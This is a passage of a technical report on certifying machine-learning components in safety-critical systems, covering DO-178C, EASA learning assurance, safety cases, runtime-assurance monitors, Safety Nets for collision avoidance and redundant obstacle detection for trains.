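|---|---|
| Met directly (14) | Low-level requirements exist, are accurate and agree with the high-level ones; high-level requirements are verifiable; the architecture is consistent; the network's test cases, procedures and results are correct |
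| Changed: met by testing the network model, not the final code (4) | Code complies with low-level requirements and is robust; test procedures and results for the code are correct |
| Not met; justified by the two-network architecture (4) | Derived low-level requirements are identified; low-level requirements trace to high-level ones; tests cover the low-level requirements; tests cover every statement |
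| Left to ordinary methods, not carried out (1) | Tests cover the ways in which components pass data and control to one another |

The group's own summary includes the last objective among the five that the architecture justifies. The group marks no objective as inapplicable, although it considers statement coverage uninformative for a network.

Some of the 14 successes also mean less than they appear to. "Low-level requirements are developed" holds because the trained network is the low-level requirement. To check the final code against it, a tester would run both on the same images and compare the outputs. This would reveal a mistake in copying the network into code, but not a mistake in what the network learned, because the code and its requirement would both contain that mistake. Only the tests against high-level requirements can find it, just as at level D.

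The work on data is more convincing. The group wrote explicit requirements for the images, covering the airport, weather, time of day, distance, camera height and sideways offset. They tagged each image with its conditions and built a tool, DataTrace, to chart how many images cover each requirement. An assessor can use such a list to find gaps. For example, the published list requires images taken 10 to 16 metres from the sign, but the system has to recognise signs up to 75 metres away. In Pai's account of a later braking system based on the same idea, the aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots and can slow by at most 6 metres per second every second. At top speed, it would need about 20 metres to stop even if it braked instantly.

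The whole level C case depends on the two networks failing independently. The group bases its argument for independence on how the networks were developed. It did not measure how often both are wrong together, although redundant networks can share errors. European policy may be a further obstacle. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, report that EASA, the European aviation regulator, allows no reduction in level simply because a learned component is part of a larger system. That wording doesn't clearly rule out a reduction for two dissimilar networks, but an applicant could not count on one. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* cites the classifier as a demonstration of compatibility up to level C, which is fair for most of the objectives but overstates compatibility with those for traceability and coverage.

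### From objectives to a safety target

A developer could meet every level D objective with a network that misses too many signs, because the objectives do not set how many misses are acceptable. That limit has to come from the numerical safety target for the aircraft system that contains the software. *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem, and Pai reworked its example.

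The system warns the crew when the aircraft nears a "no entry" sign. The pilot is still responsible for seeing the sign, so a missing or false warning counts as a minor failure, with a limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour. After the engineers divide this among the parts of the system, the sign detector may fail to confirm a sign in at most 2 × 10⁻⁴ of taxi operations. The detector examines 12 images on the approach to a sign and confirms the sign if the network finds it in at least six. It therefore fails after seven or more misses. If the network misses the sign in each image with probability *p*, and the misses are independent, then

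P(failure) = Σ C(12, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)¹²⁻ᵏ, summed over *k* = 7 to 12

where C(12, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* images out of 12. For *p* = 0.1 the result is about 5 × 10⁻⁵, well within the limit, and the limit itself corresponds to *p* ≈ 0.124. A network that misses the sign in one image out of ten would be good enough. This helps the case for level D, since many networks can manage that.

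But successive video images are not independent, as Pai acknowledges. If glare hides the sign in one image, it probably hides it in the next, and a frozen network will respond to two nearly identical images in much the same way. In the extreme case, where the network gets all 12 images right or all 12 wrong, the failure probability is 0.1, 500 times the limit. Pai uses the formula only to set the requirement and expects developers to verify it on real image sequences.

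Pai also estimates how many test images are needed to show that the measured miss rate is close to the true one. A general statistical bound requires at least 26,393 independent samples, whereas the original classifier had about 550 images in all, most of them used for training. Pai describes the bound as pessimistic, and other methods might need fewer samples.

### Later work at levels D and A

The best support for the level D view comes from a project at the avionics maker Collins Aerospace. Its network recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot and replaces a slower conventional algorithm. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works at Collins, report that the FAA agreed with the company on how to show that the network complies, and recorded the agreement in an issue paper, a document for settling novel questions case by case. Kyle Ford, an engineer at the company, said the work with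 the FAA took over a year (quoted in Evans, 2025, *Certifying the Future*).

The Collins case shows that the FAA's existing process can accommodate a network at level D. It is weaker evidence that the existing DO-178C objectives are enough, because the company also described the network's operational design domain, training data and training process. The network was also easy to specify, since the older algorithm can supply a reference answer. *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications* (2025) also treats DO-178C as incomplete even at low criticality, and adds checks on data, resilience and usability. It tries out its method on a network that distinguishes military vehicles from civilian ones.

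Dmitriev and colleagues left the autonomous variant, at level A or B, to future work. In a study for the FAA, *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) examined a hypothetical level A system that uses three cameras, each with its own network, to keep an aircraft on the runway's centre line after touchdown. They argued from three "overarching properties" instead of trying to meet DO-178C's list of objectives. The properties are intent, correctness and innocuity (roughly, that the system does what people need, does it correctly and has no unacceptable side effects). The FAA and NASA are considering them as an alternative for software that existing standards do not suit. The images again came from a simulator, and the network's error at night was four to six times its error in other conditions.

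## The view that new assurance objectives should replace the old ones

The runway sign classifier's developers accepted DO-178C's objectives and looked for ways to meet or work around each one. Regulators and standards committees are instead writing new objectives for the part of a system that learns from data. DO-178C and related standards would still apply to the rest.

The committees' case depends on separating an objective from its purpose. Nobody can measure MC/DC on a table of weights, because the table contains no true-or-false conditions. But one purpose of MC/DC was to check whether the tests were thorough, which still makes sense for a network, so the committees ask for different evidence of thoroughness.

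EASA calls this evidence "learning assurance". Its concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024) defines the term as the planned, systematic work that justifies confidence in a learned component. Developers must find and correct the errors in the learning process, and the component must meet its requirements "at a specified level of performance", work on new data and cope with difficult conditions. Conventional requirements still govern the system as a whole.

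The phrase about performance departs from DO-178C, which treats software as either correct or incorrect. In its 2025 slides, the joint SAE International and EUROCAE aviation committee describes a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or neither, but also equates safety in machine learning with performance at set thresholds. The two ideas are consistent if the requirement itself includes an error rate. A network that misses one sign in ten is then "correct" if its requirement allows one miss in ten. The system engineers have to show that the aircraft is safe with a component that will sometimes be wrong, as Pai tried to do for the braking system.

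### The W-shaped process

The process comes from a project that EASA ran with Daedalean, a Swiss maker of flight software, from July 2019 to March 2020. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes its steps and reports on a second project, which ended in May 2021. The example network guided landings in the first project and spotted other aircraft in the second. Daedalean's engineers and EASA's staff wrote the reports together. The engineers knew the practical difficulties, but their company hoped to certify products of this kind.

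The new process puts two conventional V-shaped development cycles side by side to make a W. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025) explains that developers design and check the trained model in the first V, then implement it and verify it on the aircraft's own hardware in the second. For example, a neural network that looks for fire in camera images of a cargo hold would be checked first as a trained model and again on the aircraft's hardware.

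System engineers first set requirements for how small a fire the network must detect, how quickly it must do so, and how often it may miss one. They also write down the operational design domain, the conditions in which the network has to work. For a cargo hold, these might include the lighting, the load and the dust on the lens. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) treats defining these conditions as central to learning assurance, because the data requirements follow from them. Those requirements might specify how many images to collect of a dark, full hold, and how accurately people must mark the flames.

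In data management, people collect the images, label them and divide them into three sets. Developers train the network on the first set, compare versions on the second (the validation set), and keep the third for the final test. The sets have to be independent. Two successive frames from one video are almost identical, so if one is in the training set and the other is in the test set, the network can score well because it has memorised the scene.

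Before training starts, the developers choose the measures of success, the network designs they will try and the rule for picking a winner. They then train and compare versions until one is good enough, and only after that do they use the test set. Cima and colleagues correct the wording of the 2020 report, which could suggest that developers use the test set to choose the model. Developers may try several models on the test set, but they have to control this carefully or the result no longer predicts performance on new data. The runway sign team studied failures on its test images and then retrained, a practice this rule restricts.

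Verifying the trained model produces an estimate of how well it will do on unseen images and a list of the cases where it fails. The safety engineers need that list. If the network misses fires behind tall pallets, for instance, they might add a second camera.

The second V starts with implementation. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025) describes how the draft aviation standard, ED-324, handles this step. Developers write a description of the trained model that contains everything needed to calculate its outputs but leaves out training details such as the learning rate. Programmers implement that description and show that the result preserves the model's meaning. This takes care because a small aircraft computer may store numbers less precisely than the computers used for training. A weight of −0.0312 stored in steps of 0.01 becomes −0.03, a change of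 about 4 per cent. One change like this hardly matters, but a million of them could alter the answer for a borderline image. If the implementation loses a required property, the developers have to correct it.

Finally, the developers test the implemented network on the target computer. They measure its running time and memory use as they would for any program, and check that it is still accurate. A separate review confirms that they used the data properly throughout and that the data matched the requirements. The system then goes through ordinary testing against its own requirements.

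Most of the second V is familiar engineering. The FAA makes the same division in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024), which regards a trained model as a mathematical function and calls the implementation of that function "entirely traditional". The certification gap is therefore mostly in the first V.

### What takes the place of coverage

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* lists EASA's main demands on the trained model: representativeness, measurable limits on generalisation error, verification against a formal specification, and stable and robust behaviour across the whole operational design domain. The table applies these and related objectives to the cargo fire network. The last column gives only the nearest match in conventional practice.

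| New objective | What the developers show | Nearest conventional evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Data completeness | The images cover all the listed conditions, including a dark, full hold | Tests cover every requirement |
| Data representativeness | Conditions are about as common in the data as in service | None |
| Generalisation bound | The network's error on new images will stay below a stated figure | Structural coverage, as a sign of thorough testing |
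| Stability | Slight camera noise does not change the answer, and slight changes to the training data do not produce a very different network | None |
| Robustness | The network still performs acceptably with glare or a smeared lens | Tests with abnormal inputs |
| Preserved meaning | The implemented network behaves like the trained one | Code complies with low-level requirements |

A generalisation bound limits how much worse a network can do on new data than in its test. For one fixed network and *n* independent test images, an inequality due to the statistician Wassily Hoeffding gives, with confidence 1 − δ,

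true error rate ≤ measured error rate + √(ln(1/δ) ÷ 2*n*)

With 10,000 images and 95 per cent confidence, the last term is about 0.012. If the network got 2 per cent of the test images wrong, its true error rate is at most about 3.2 per cent. The developers would need a hundred times as many images to shrink the margin to a tenth.

The inequality holds only if the test images are independent of one another, come from the same conditions as the images in service, and had no influence on the choice of network. Much of the W-shaped process exists to make these assumptions true, which is a better reason for it than its resemblance to the old V. Separating the data sets helps keep the test images from influencing the choice of network, and the work on representativeness helps ensure that they match the conditions in service.

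But the bound covers only the average. If smoke from damp cargo appears in 1 per cent of the images and the network misses all of it, the overall error rate can still be 2 per cent. Testing each condition separately would fix this, but it would take many more images. If the engineers list six conditions with four settings each, there are 4,096 combinations. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, gives the usual rule that *n* independent trials without a failure put the failure rate below about 3/*n* at 95 per cent confidence. By this rule, the engineers need 300 images with no misses to show a miss rate below 1 per cent in a single combination, and over 1.2 million images to show it in all of them.

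A generalisation bound also serves only some of the purposes of structural coverage. It helps show that testing was thorough, but it does not force people to write detailed requirements, and it does not reveal behaviour that nobody asked for, such as the maintenance flag in the cargo-fire program. EASA lists the absence of unintended behaviour among the challenges its guidance must meet, and the FAA calls assurance against unacceptable side effects the largest challenge for AI.

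EASA concedes that current technology may not be good enough to meet some of its objectives. It has sponsored research on methods, including the MLEAP project, which studied generalisation, data completeness and robustness. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* adds that statistical testing alone cannot satisfy the objectives, because no finite test set covers every possible input.

### Where the aviation rules stand

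None of this is binding yet. EASA can refer to the concept paper in a particular certification project, but describes it as neither definitive nor detailed guidance. Its first proposed rules, NPA 2025-07, respond to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems and set general specifications for AI assurance, human factors and ethics across aviation. A second proposal will attach these specifications to the rules for each field, such as aircraft design or air traffic management. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* gave 2026 as the expected date for that proposal. Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) reported in September that it had not yet appeared and that EASA had not yet answered the comments on the first.

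EASA's plans use two separate scales. Its levels of AI describe how much authority a system has. At Level 1 the system assists a person, at Level 2 it can act under a person's full oversight, and at Level 3 it has authority to decide and act, with remote supervision or none. The design assurance levels, A to E, describe how bad a failure would be. The draft Issue 03 of the concept paper (EASA, 2026) extends it to Level 3 and also covers reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and symbolic AI. Covering a wider range of systems does not in itself mean that EASA will accept AI where a failure would be more dangerous.

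The 2024 concept paper limits the danger directly by excluding learned components from levels A and B at first, because methods for meeting some of the hardest objectives at those levels do not yet exist. For unsupervised learning, which uses training examples without labels, the highest level allowed is D. Once it has more experience, EASA will also revisit its ban on reducing assurance levels within a learned component. That ban may be an obstacle to the runway sign classifier's two-network design.

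ED-324, which SAE International would publish as ARP6983, would give manufacturers a common way to meet the regulators' demands. The draft covers only frozen networks trained on labelled examples, up to level C, and leaves out information security and human factors. SAE's first ballot ended in April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now gives a target of 31 December 2026. The worked use cases and supporting information are due in June 2027, so early users would have the objectives for at least six months without the official examples.

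The FAA considers its regulations adequate for a learned system but its software guidance inadequate. The regulations require equipment to do its intended job and not to create unacceptable hazards when it fails, however it was built. The guidance calls for traceability, which the FAA accepts is lost when designers cannot derive requirements describing a network's internal workings. For now, the FAA and each applicant agree in an issue paper on the evidence needed. The FAA's 2024 roadmap planned a policy statement and a policy memo in draft by the end of that year, and papers on particular uses in early 2026. It gave no date for advisory circulars, the usual form of general guidance. According to the roadmap, regulators might agree on methods for highly critical systems in three to five years.

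Some in industry see less need for a new framework. Kyle Ford of Collins Aerospace told a 2025 panel, as Evans reports, "I don't think we need to reinvent assurance." He would judge each feature by its behaviour and its effect on safety, regardless of how engineers implemented it. This approach suits his company's altitude network, because an older algorithm can supply the right answers. For a network that recognises objects, someone still has to decide which behaviour to test and how much of it.

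The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants AI to meet the same standards as any other aircraft system, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. It considers systems unsuitable for safety-critical use if people cannot understand or track how they reach a decision. EASA (2026) agrees that AI cannot lower safety expectations, but asks for explanations fit for their purpose, which requires less than fully understanding the network's weights.

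### Cars and industrial equipment

The car industry has ISO/PAS 8800, *Road Vehicles — Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, which supplements ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise without a malfunction. Under it, developers derive safety requirements for the learned component from those for the vehicle. They manage each data set much as they would software, with requirements, a design, verification and maintenance. They analyse the component's errors, combine the results into an argument that it is safe, and keep checking that argument once the cars are on the road. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is provisional, and ISO has to convert it into another kind of document or withdraw it within six years.

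In industry, ISO/IEC TR 5469 is a technical report and imposes no requirements. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will supply the requirements that the draft third edition of IEC 61508 needs for class II, the middle class of AI technology. The aviation documents exclude components whose failure would be too serious, while the industrial draft excludes technology for which nobody knows adequate methods. A learned model in class II could therefore in principle perform a function at a high SIL if it met the additional requirements.

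| Document | Field | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NPA 2025-07 | European aviation | Proposed on 10 November 2025; comments closed in March 2026 |
| Second EASA proposal | European aviation | Still to come in September 2026 |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 03 | European aviation | Draft of 3 June 2026; comments closed on 12 August |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Aviation | Draft; target 31 December 2026 |
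| FAA roadmap | American aviation | First version, July 2024 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Cars | In use since December 2024 |
| ISO 26262, third edition | Cars | In preparation; the current edition dates from 2018 |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Industry and other fields | In use since January 2024; TS 22440 is to succeed it |
| IEC 61508, third edition | Industry | Software part at final-text stage since June 2026; publication expected in early 2027 |
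| UL 4600 | Autonomous vehicles | In use since 2020 |

The lists of new objectives do not agree closely. *Toward a Machine Learning Development Lifecycle for Product Certification and Approval* (Kaakai, Dmitriev and colleagues, 2022) compared seven earlier documents, including EASA's first concept paper and UL 4600, with the objectives that the aviation committee was drafting. Only three of the seven covered more than half of those objectives, partly because the committee measured the others against its own list. Even so, a company cannot assume that evidence gathered under one document will satisfy another.

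Kaakai's co-author Dmitriev also led the work on the runway sign classifier. An engineer can think that DO-178C already accommodates a network at level D and still want new objectives for level C.

### Safety cases and UL 4600

The W-shaped process still gives developers objectives chosen by a committee, whereas a safety case requires them to supply the reasoning themselves. They start with a claim about the system, divide it into smaller claims, and support each with evidence and an argument. For the cargo fire network, the main claim might be that it detects fires reliably enough for the aircraft to meet its safety target. The smaller claims would be that the listed conditions include everything likely to matter in a hold, that the test images represent those conditions, and that the installed network performs as well as the trained one.

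An assessor can challenge any step in a safety case. Suppose the developers photographed 12 loading patterns. A checklist might require only that they covered the patterns in the data requirements. In a safety case, they have to explain why 12 are enough, and the assessor can ask for a thirteenth. This answers Rushby's complaint that the committees behind the older standards seldom wrote down their reasoning. Tan mentions two methods for constructing safety cases. AMLAS is a method for building one in stages for a machine-learning component, and Assurance 2.0, which Rushby developed with Robin Bloomfield, is intended to make the arguments stricter.

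UL 4600 requires a safety case for vehicles that drive themselves without human supervision. Underwriters Laboratories, an American safety organisation, first published it in 2020. The standard contains long lists of topics that the case must address, so that developers do not overlook any. Developers propose and defend their own pass mark for a perception network and their own acceptable number of deaths per mile, since the standard sets neither, and an independent assessor reviews the case. They also choose measurements, called safety performance indicators, that can show whether a claim is false in service. If the case assumes that the vehicle fails to detect a cyclist no more than once in a given distance, and the fleet's records show more failures, the developers have to revise the case or the vehicle.

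This flexibility suits neural networks, for which there is no agreed list of evidence, but it also makes the result depend heavily on the people involved. Developers choose which claims to make and look for evidence that supports them, and two assessors may disagree about whether an argument is strong enough. A safety case can show that a claim about the data is weak, but the missing evidence still has to come from elsewhere.

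### Whether "complete data" is a specification under another name

A sceptic can make this objection to the whole programme. If the cargo fire engineers collect images for all 4,096 combinations on their list, they show that the data are complete with respect to the list. If nobody thought of steam from damp cargo, or of foil wrapping that reflects the lights, the chart they show an assessor will still have no gaps. To know that the list is complete, they would have to know everything about an image that could affect whether the network recognises a fire, and they chose a network partly because they could not write that down. On this view, the engineers cannot show that their data are "complete and representative" without the specification they lack.

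One reply from regulators and committees is that a cargo hold is easier to describe than a fire. Engineers can list lighting and loads without defining what a flame looks like, and the people who label the images supply that knowledge through examples. TR 5469 makes a similar argument when it specifies the data for a pedestrian detector without defining what a pedestrian looks like. This narrows the problem considerably but does not remove it, because the network may respond to image features that no engineer thought to list.

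If engineers record images in randomly chosen holds on ordinary flights, foil wrapping will appear about as often as it does in service, even if nobody thought to list it. A representative sample can therefore partly make up for an incomplete list. Sampling works best for common conditions, though, and fires in cargo holds are far too rare to sample. Engineers have to stage or simulate them, so they still need a list of which fires to include.

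Conventional software has a related weakness. Tan cites Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson's argument that meeting a specification satisfies the real requirement only if the engineers' knowledge of the world is also right. A hand-written fire-detection program can also fail because nobody thought of steam. This is a fair reply to anyone who holds networks to a standard that no software meets. But a reviewer can read the hand-written program and see that it responds only to smoke and heat. With a network, the engineers have to worry about both whether the images match the world and what the network learned from them.

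In its roadmap, the FAA treated the question as open and asked for research on whether a designer can adequately describe the environment in which a learned system will operate. The objection therefore succeeds against any claim that the new evidence is equivalent to the old. It is a weaker argument against accepting the new evidence at level C or D, where a failure should not be catastrophic and the engineers have a numerical target for misses.

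EASA does not expect learning assurance to be enough on its own. Its framework has a separate part for the risk that remains when developers cannot satisfy every objective or understand enough of the "black box". Tan reports that Bloomfield and Rushby would handle such a network through the design of the surrounding system, for example by adding a guard that engineers can assure more strongly than the network.

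## The view that conventional software should guard the network

Engineers can also leave the network uncertified and design the system so that the network cannot cause an accident by itself. The network does the difficult work, and a small conventional program checks its output and takes over when the network is about to cause harm. The existing standards suit that program well.

*Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020), a set of slides from Collins Aerospace, argues that a learned component can be allowed to behave unexpectedly as long as the architecture around it keeps that behavior from affecting safety. A good guard would block the behavior without anyone having to find its cause in the weights.

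### A monitor, a switch and a fallback

This design is older than the current interest in neural networks. Lui Sha, Bruce Krogh and Danbing Seto of Carnegie Mellon University worked on it in the 1990s and 2000s as the Simplex architecture, according to *Runtime Assurance for Complex Autonomy*, a set of slides from the American engineering company Barron Associates. The US Air Force later paid Barron Associates to extend the design to include several recovery actions instead of one.

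In this design, a complex function, such as a neural network, normally controls the aircraft while a monitor watches for danger. If the monitor raises an alarm, a switch transfers control to a simple fallback. ASTM, an international standards organisation, turned the design into an aviation standard, F3269. The first edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (2017), covered only unmanned aircraft. The second, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), drops "unmanned" from its title, and its worked examples include a machine-learning autopilot. ASTM presents the method as an alternative or an addition to "design-time assurance", the evidence that developers produce before the software flies.

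Suppose a network flies a small drone, and the drone must not hit the ground. The fallback is a plain command to climb. If the drone is descending at *v* metres per second, the switch takes *t* seconds to act, and the fallback can slow the descent by *a* metres per second every second, then the drone will lose this much height before it levels out:

height lost = *v* × *t* + *v*² ÷ 2*a*

At 20 metres per second, with *t* = 1 and *a* = 5, the drone loses 20 + 40 = 60 metres. At half the speed it loses only 20. The monitor and the switch then need just a few lines:

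```
v = max(0, descent_rate)
if height > v*t + v*v/(2*a) + margin
    command = network_command
else
    command = climb
```

DO-178C suits this program. An engineer can trace each line to a requirement, test the program at heights just above and below the boundary, and measure how much of the code those tests cover. Nobody has to explain why the network was making the aircraft descend, and retraining the network would not change the program.

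*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as separating capability from authority. The network proposes what to do, but its commands reach the controls only while the safety conditions hold. The fallback doesn't have to match the network's abilities. For example, a drone's fallback can keep it safe by climbing away from the ground, even if the parcel isn't delivered.

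### When the monitor can carry the whole safety claim

The developers can do without evidence about the network only if several conditions hold together:

- The monitor can measure the danger without the network's help. Height and rate of descent meet this condition.
- The monitored boundary covers every way in which the network could cause harm. A check on height above the ground does not stop the drone from flying into a mast.
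- The alarm comes while the fallback can still succeed. In the example, an alarm at 40 metres would be too late.
- The fallback is safe in every situation in which it might take over.
- The monitor, switch, fallback and sensors meet the integrity level that the hazard requires, and the network cannot disturb them. ASTM sets the level of these components by a safety assessment.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes two ways engineers check the fallback. Some verify it thoroughly in advance, along with the monitor and the decision logic. Others check it in flight, using a program that calculates where the fallback would take the aircraft from its present state. The aircraft can always return to the latest path that passed the check.

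In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) used in-flight checks to allow a fallback that is hard to verify, such as another neural network, and proved that the architecture is safe. In one case study it prevented collisions within groups of F-16 fighters, even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands. These checks depend on an accurate model of how the aircraft move, so developers need evidence for that model instead of for the networks.

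EASA's ban on reducing the assurance level of a learned component may also be an obstacle, because a European applicant could build a sound guard and still have to supply evidence about the network.

### Safety Nets: correcting every wrong answer in advance

The drone's monitor responds only once danger develops, but in aircraft collision avoidance, engineers can list all of a network's mistakes before take-off. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) studied this method in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, published in August 2026.

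ACAS X is the planned successor to the system that now warns airline crews about nearby aircraft and tells them how to avoid a collision. Its designers calculated a score for each possible piece of advice in each situation and stored the scores in a table. The original table takes up hundreds of gigabytes, and even a much reduced version needs more than 4 gigabytes, while a current flight management computer might have 512 megabytes of memory. A neural network can store almost the same advice in far less space, but a single wrong answer could turn an aircraft towards the one it should avoid.

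The DLR team worked with two simplified, open-source systems. The horizontal system advises the pilot to turn left or right, weakly or strongly, or reports that there is no conflict. The vertical system has nine possible answers, including instructions to climb or descend at a certain rate. The team built each Safety Net as follows:

1. Train the networks on the entire table.
2. Run them on every grid point, meaning every combination of input values in the table, and compare their answers with the table's.
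3. Wherever a network is wrong, store the right answer in a correction table.
4. In flight, round the measured situation to the nearest grid point and look there first in the correction table. Use the network's answer only if the correction table has no entry.

Training and testing on the same data would normally break a basic rule of EASA's W-shaped process, but here the developers want the network to memorise the data. The system rounds every input to a grid point, so the network never receives an input it wasn't trained on.

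| | Horizontal system | Vertical system |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points, all networks together | 2,151,680 | 36,481,185 |
| Points on which the networks are right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the correction tables | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

The networks are wrong at about 7,500 grid points in the horizontal system and 814,000 in the vertical one, and the correction tables cover them all. A worse network would need a longer correction table, but the combined system would still give the right answer at every grid point. The DLR team therefore argues that a Safety Net meets EASA's demand for a limit on generalisation error, and that this limit is exactly zero. It is also fast enough for ACAS X, which needs about one answer a second, since each answer takes less than 50 millionths of a second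 on an ordinary workstation processor.

The study's evidence for correctness is much stronger than its evidence for compression, and the savings in memory are less impressive than the comparison with 4 GiB suggests. That figure is for ACAS X itself, and the two simplified systems cover only a small part of it. Listing the right advice for every grid point, at one byte each, would take about 2.1 MiB for the horizontal system and 34.8 MiB for the vertical one. Each Safety Net is larger than the corresponding list. The DLR team estimates that more compact storage would shrink the vertical system to about 20 MiB, which is smaller than the list. In the horizontal system, the networks alone are larger than the list.

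### Between the grid points, and at full scale

The system is guaranteed to give the table's answer for the nearest grid point, but that may not be the right answer for the aircraft's actual position. The horizontal system's grid has bearings 9 degrees apart, so rounding can change the other aircraft's bearing by up to 4.5 degrees. At a distance of 40,000 feet, that is about 3,100 feet to one side. The grid's distances are also widely spaced when the aircraft are far apart, with no points between 40,000 and 48,000 feet. The original table-based systems blend the scores of neighbouring points instead of rounding.

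Rounding does have the advantage that the network receives only inputs on which the developers have checked it. Engineers still need to study whether the grid is fine enough, but they can do so without looking inside the network.

An earlier Safety Net, from 2021, came closer to covering the space between the points. Its developers divided the possible situations into 304,000 boxes and used formal verification to compare the network with the table throughout each box. Where they could not confirm agreement, they stored the table's answer. But the boxes covered only one speed for each aircraft and one value of the time to closest approach. Other formal proofs about collision-avoidance networks, such as those made with the Reluplex tool, establish selected properties rather than agreement with the whole table.

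A full-scale system would be much larger. The horizontal system assumes that both aircraft fly at 200 feet per second, whereas the real standard covers speeds from 0 to 600 knots and longer distances. The DLR team estimates that a full grid with similar spacing would have about 1.2 billion points, compared with 53,792 for one of the present horizontal networks. If a network were still wrong on 0.35 per cent of them, its correction table would need over four million entries instead of about 190. The network would probably have to be larger too, because it would have more complicated advice to store.

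The method works because the table was a complete specification and a computer could go through all of it. The pessimistic argument about missing specifications does not apply here, since the designers had chosen an answer for every grid point before anyone trained a network. Some of those answers could still be wrong, and a Safety Net would copy them.

Perception tasks have neither advantage. The number of possible greyscale images of just 128 by 128 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, is over 39,000 digits long, and nobody has a table that gives the right answer for each image.

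### Freight trains: confining the network to perception

Railway researchers have tried to limit the problem by using networks only for perception and keeping all decisions in conventional software. *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Peleska, Brüning and colleagues, 2023) proposes such a design for unstaffed freight trains on open track.

A central controller, called the kernel, decides when to brake. It follows fixed rules, and its developers can certify it at SIL 4 under the existing European rail standards. If an obstacle is far away, the kernel slows the train with the ordinary brakes in case the track clears. If the obstacle is too close, it uses the emergency brakes. The signalling system already keeps other trains off the line, so the obstacle detector only has to find obstacles such as people, fallen trees and cars on level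 crossings. The developers would assess this detector under UL 4600, because the rail standards give no guidance on machine learning.

Each detection module has two channels with separate cameras, processors and power supplies. One channel uses a neural network and the other can use conventional image processing. If either channel reports an obstacle, the module reports one. When the two disagree about the distance, the module reports the shorter one, and if they contradict each other for long, it also signals a fault. The comparator in the runway sign classifier instead suppressed a warning that only one network gave.

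Peleska and colleagues assume that each channel misses 4 per cent of obstacles. If the misses are independent, both channels miss the same obstacle with probability 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016. They also assume that an obstacle or a badly degraded image occurs twice a day, so a single module would fail about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ times an hour. The tolerable rate is 10⁻⁷, which corresponds to SIL 3. (They consider SIL 3 strict enough because a freight train collision endangers fewer people than a passenger train collision.) One module is therefore far from good enough, and they combine three, with an emergency stop whenever the modules disagree:

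missed obstacles per hour = 2/24 × 0.0016³ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰

This is about 300 times better than the target. Two modules would miss it narrowly, at 2.1 × 10⁻⁷.

The result depends almost entirely on the channels failing independently. If all six share a blind spot that covers one obstacle in a thousand, the rate is 2/24 × 0.001, or about 8 × 10⁻⁵ an hour, over 800 times the limit. To meet the limit, the channels would have to miss fewer than about one obstacle in 830,000 together. Fog and snow can cause such shared misses, but the sensors can usually detect that their images have become useless, and the train then stops.

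*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) proposes a statistical test for the remaining cases. Software identifies the pixels that led each channel to its answer, and the test checks whether the two sets of pixels are related. For example, one channel might recognise a car by its wheels and the other by its radiator grille. Finding that the sets are unrelated is useful evidence that the channels use different methods, but it does not prove that their errors are independent, since darkness can hide a car's wheels and grille together.

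Peleska and colleagues acknowledge other limits to their study. The rail standards accept this kind of redundancy argument only for random hardware faults, which do not include blind spots left by training. Published error rates for camera-based detection stop at 120 kilometres per hour, so the proposal excludes high-speed trains. The team tested its method for analysing networks only on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, because no public collection of railway obstacle images existed.

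With this design, the certification gap does not affect braking or route control, which is a real gain. But the safety claim still depends on the network. If all three modules miss a fallen tree, the kernel will correctly follow its rules and keep the train moving.

### A monitor for perception has to perceive

The drone's monitor could measure height directly, but a monitor that checks whether a network has missed a pedestrian must also detect pedestrians. If a simple program could do that reliably, the engineers would not need the network.

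Some monitors avoid the problem by testing how stable the network's answer is. In *DEM*, Katz, Levy and colleagues (2024) make many slightly altered copies of an image and run the same network on each. The monitor accepts the original answer if enough of the others match it, and otherwise passes the image to a human expert. The method targets adversarial inputs, which are images with tiny changes that cause a wrong answer. It can often detect them because further small changes alter the answer again. But a network that has never learned to recognise a person in a wheelchair may give the same wrong answer for every copy, and the monitor would accept it. In a moving vehicle, there may also be no time to ask an expert.

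Another approach uses conventional image processing to check the objects that a network has marked. Because it checks only marked objects, it can expose a false detection but not a missed obstacle, which is usually the more dangerous error.

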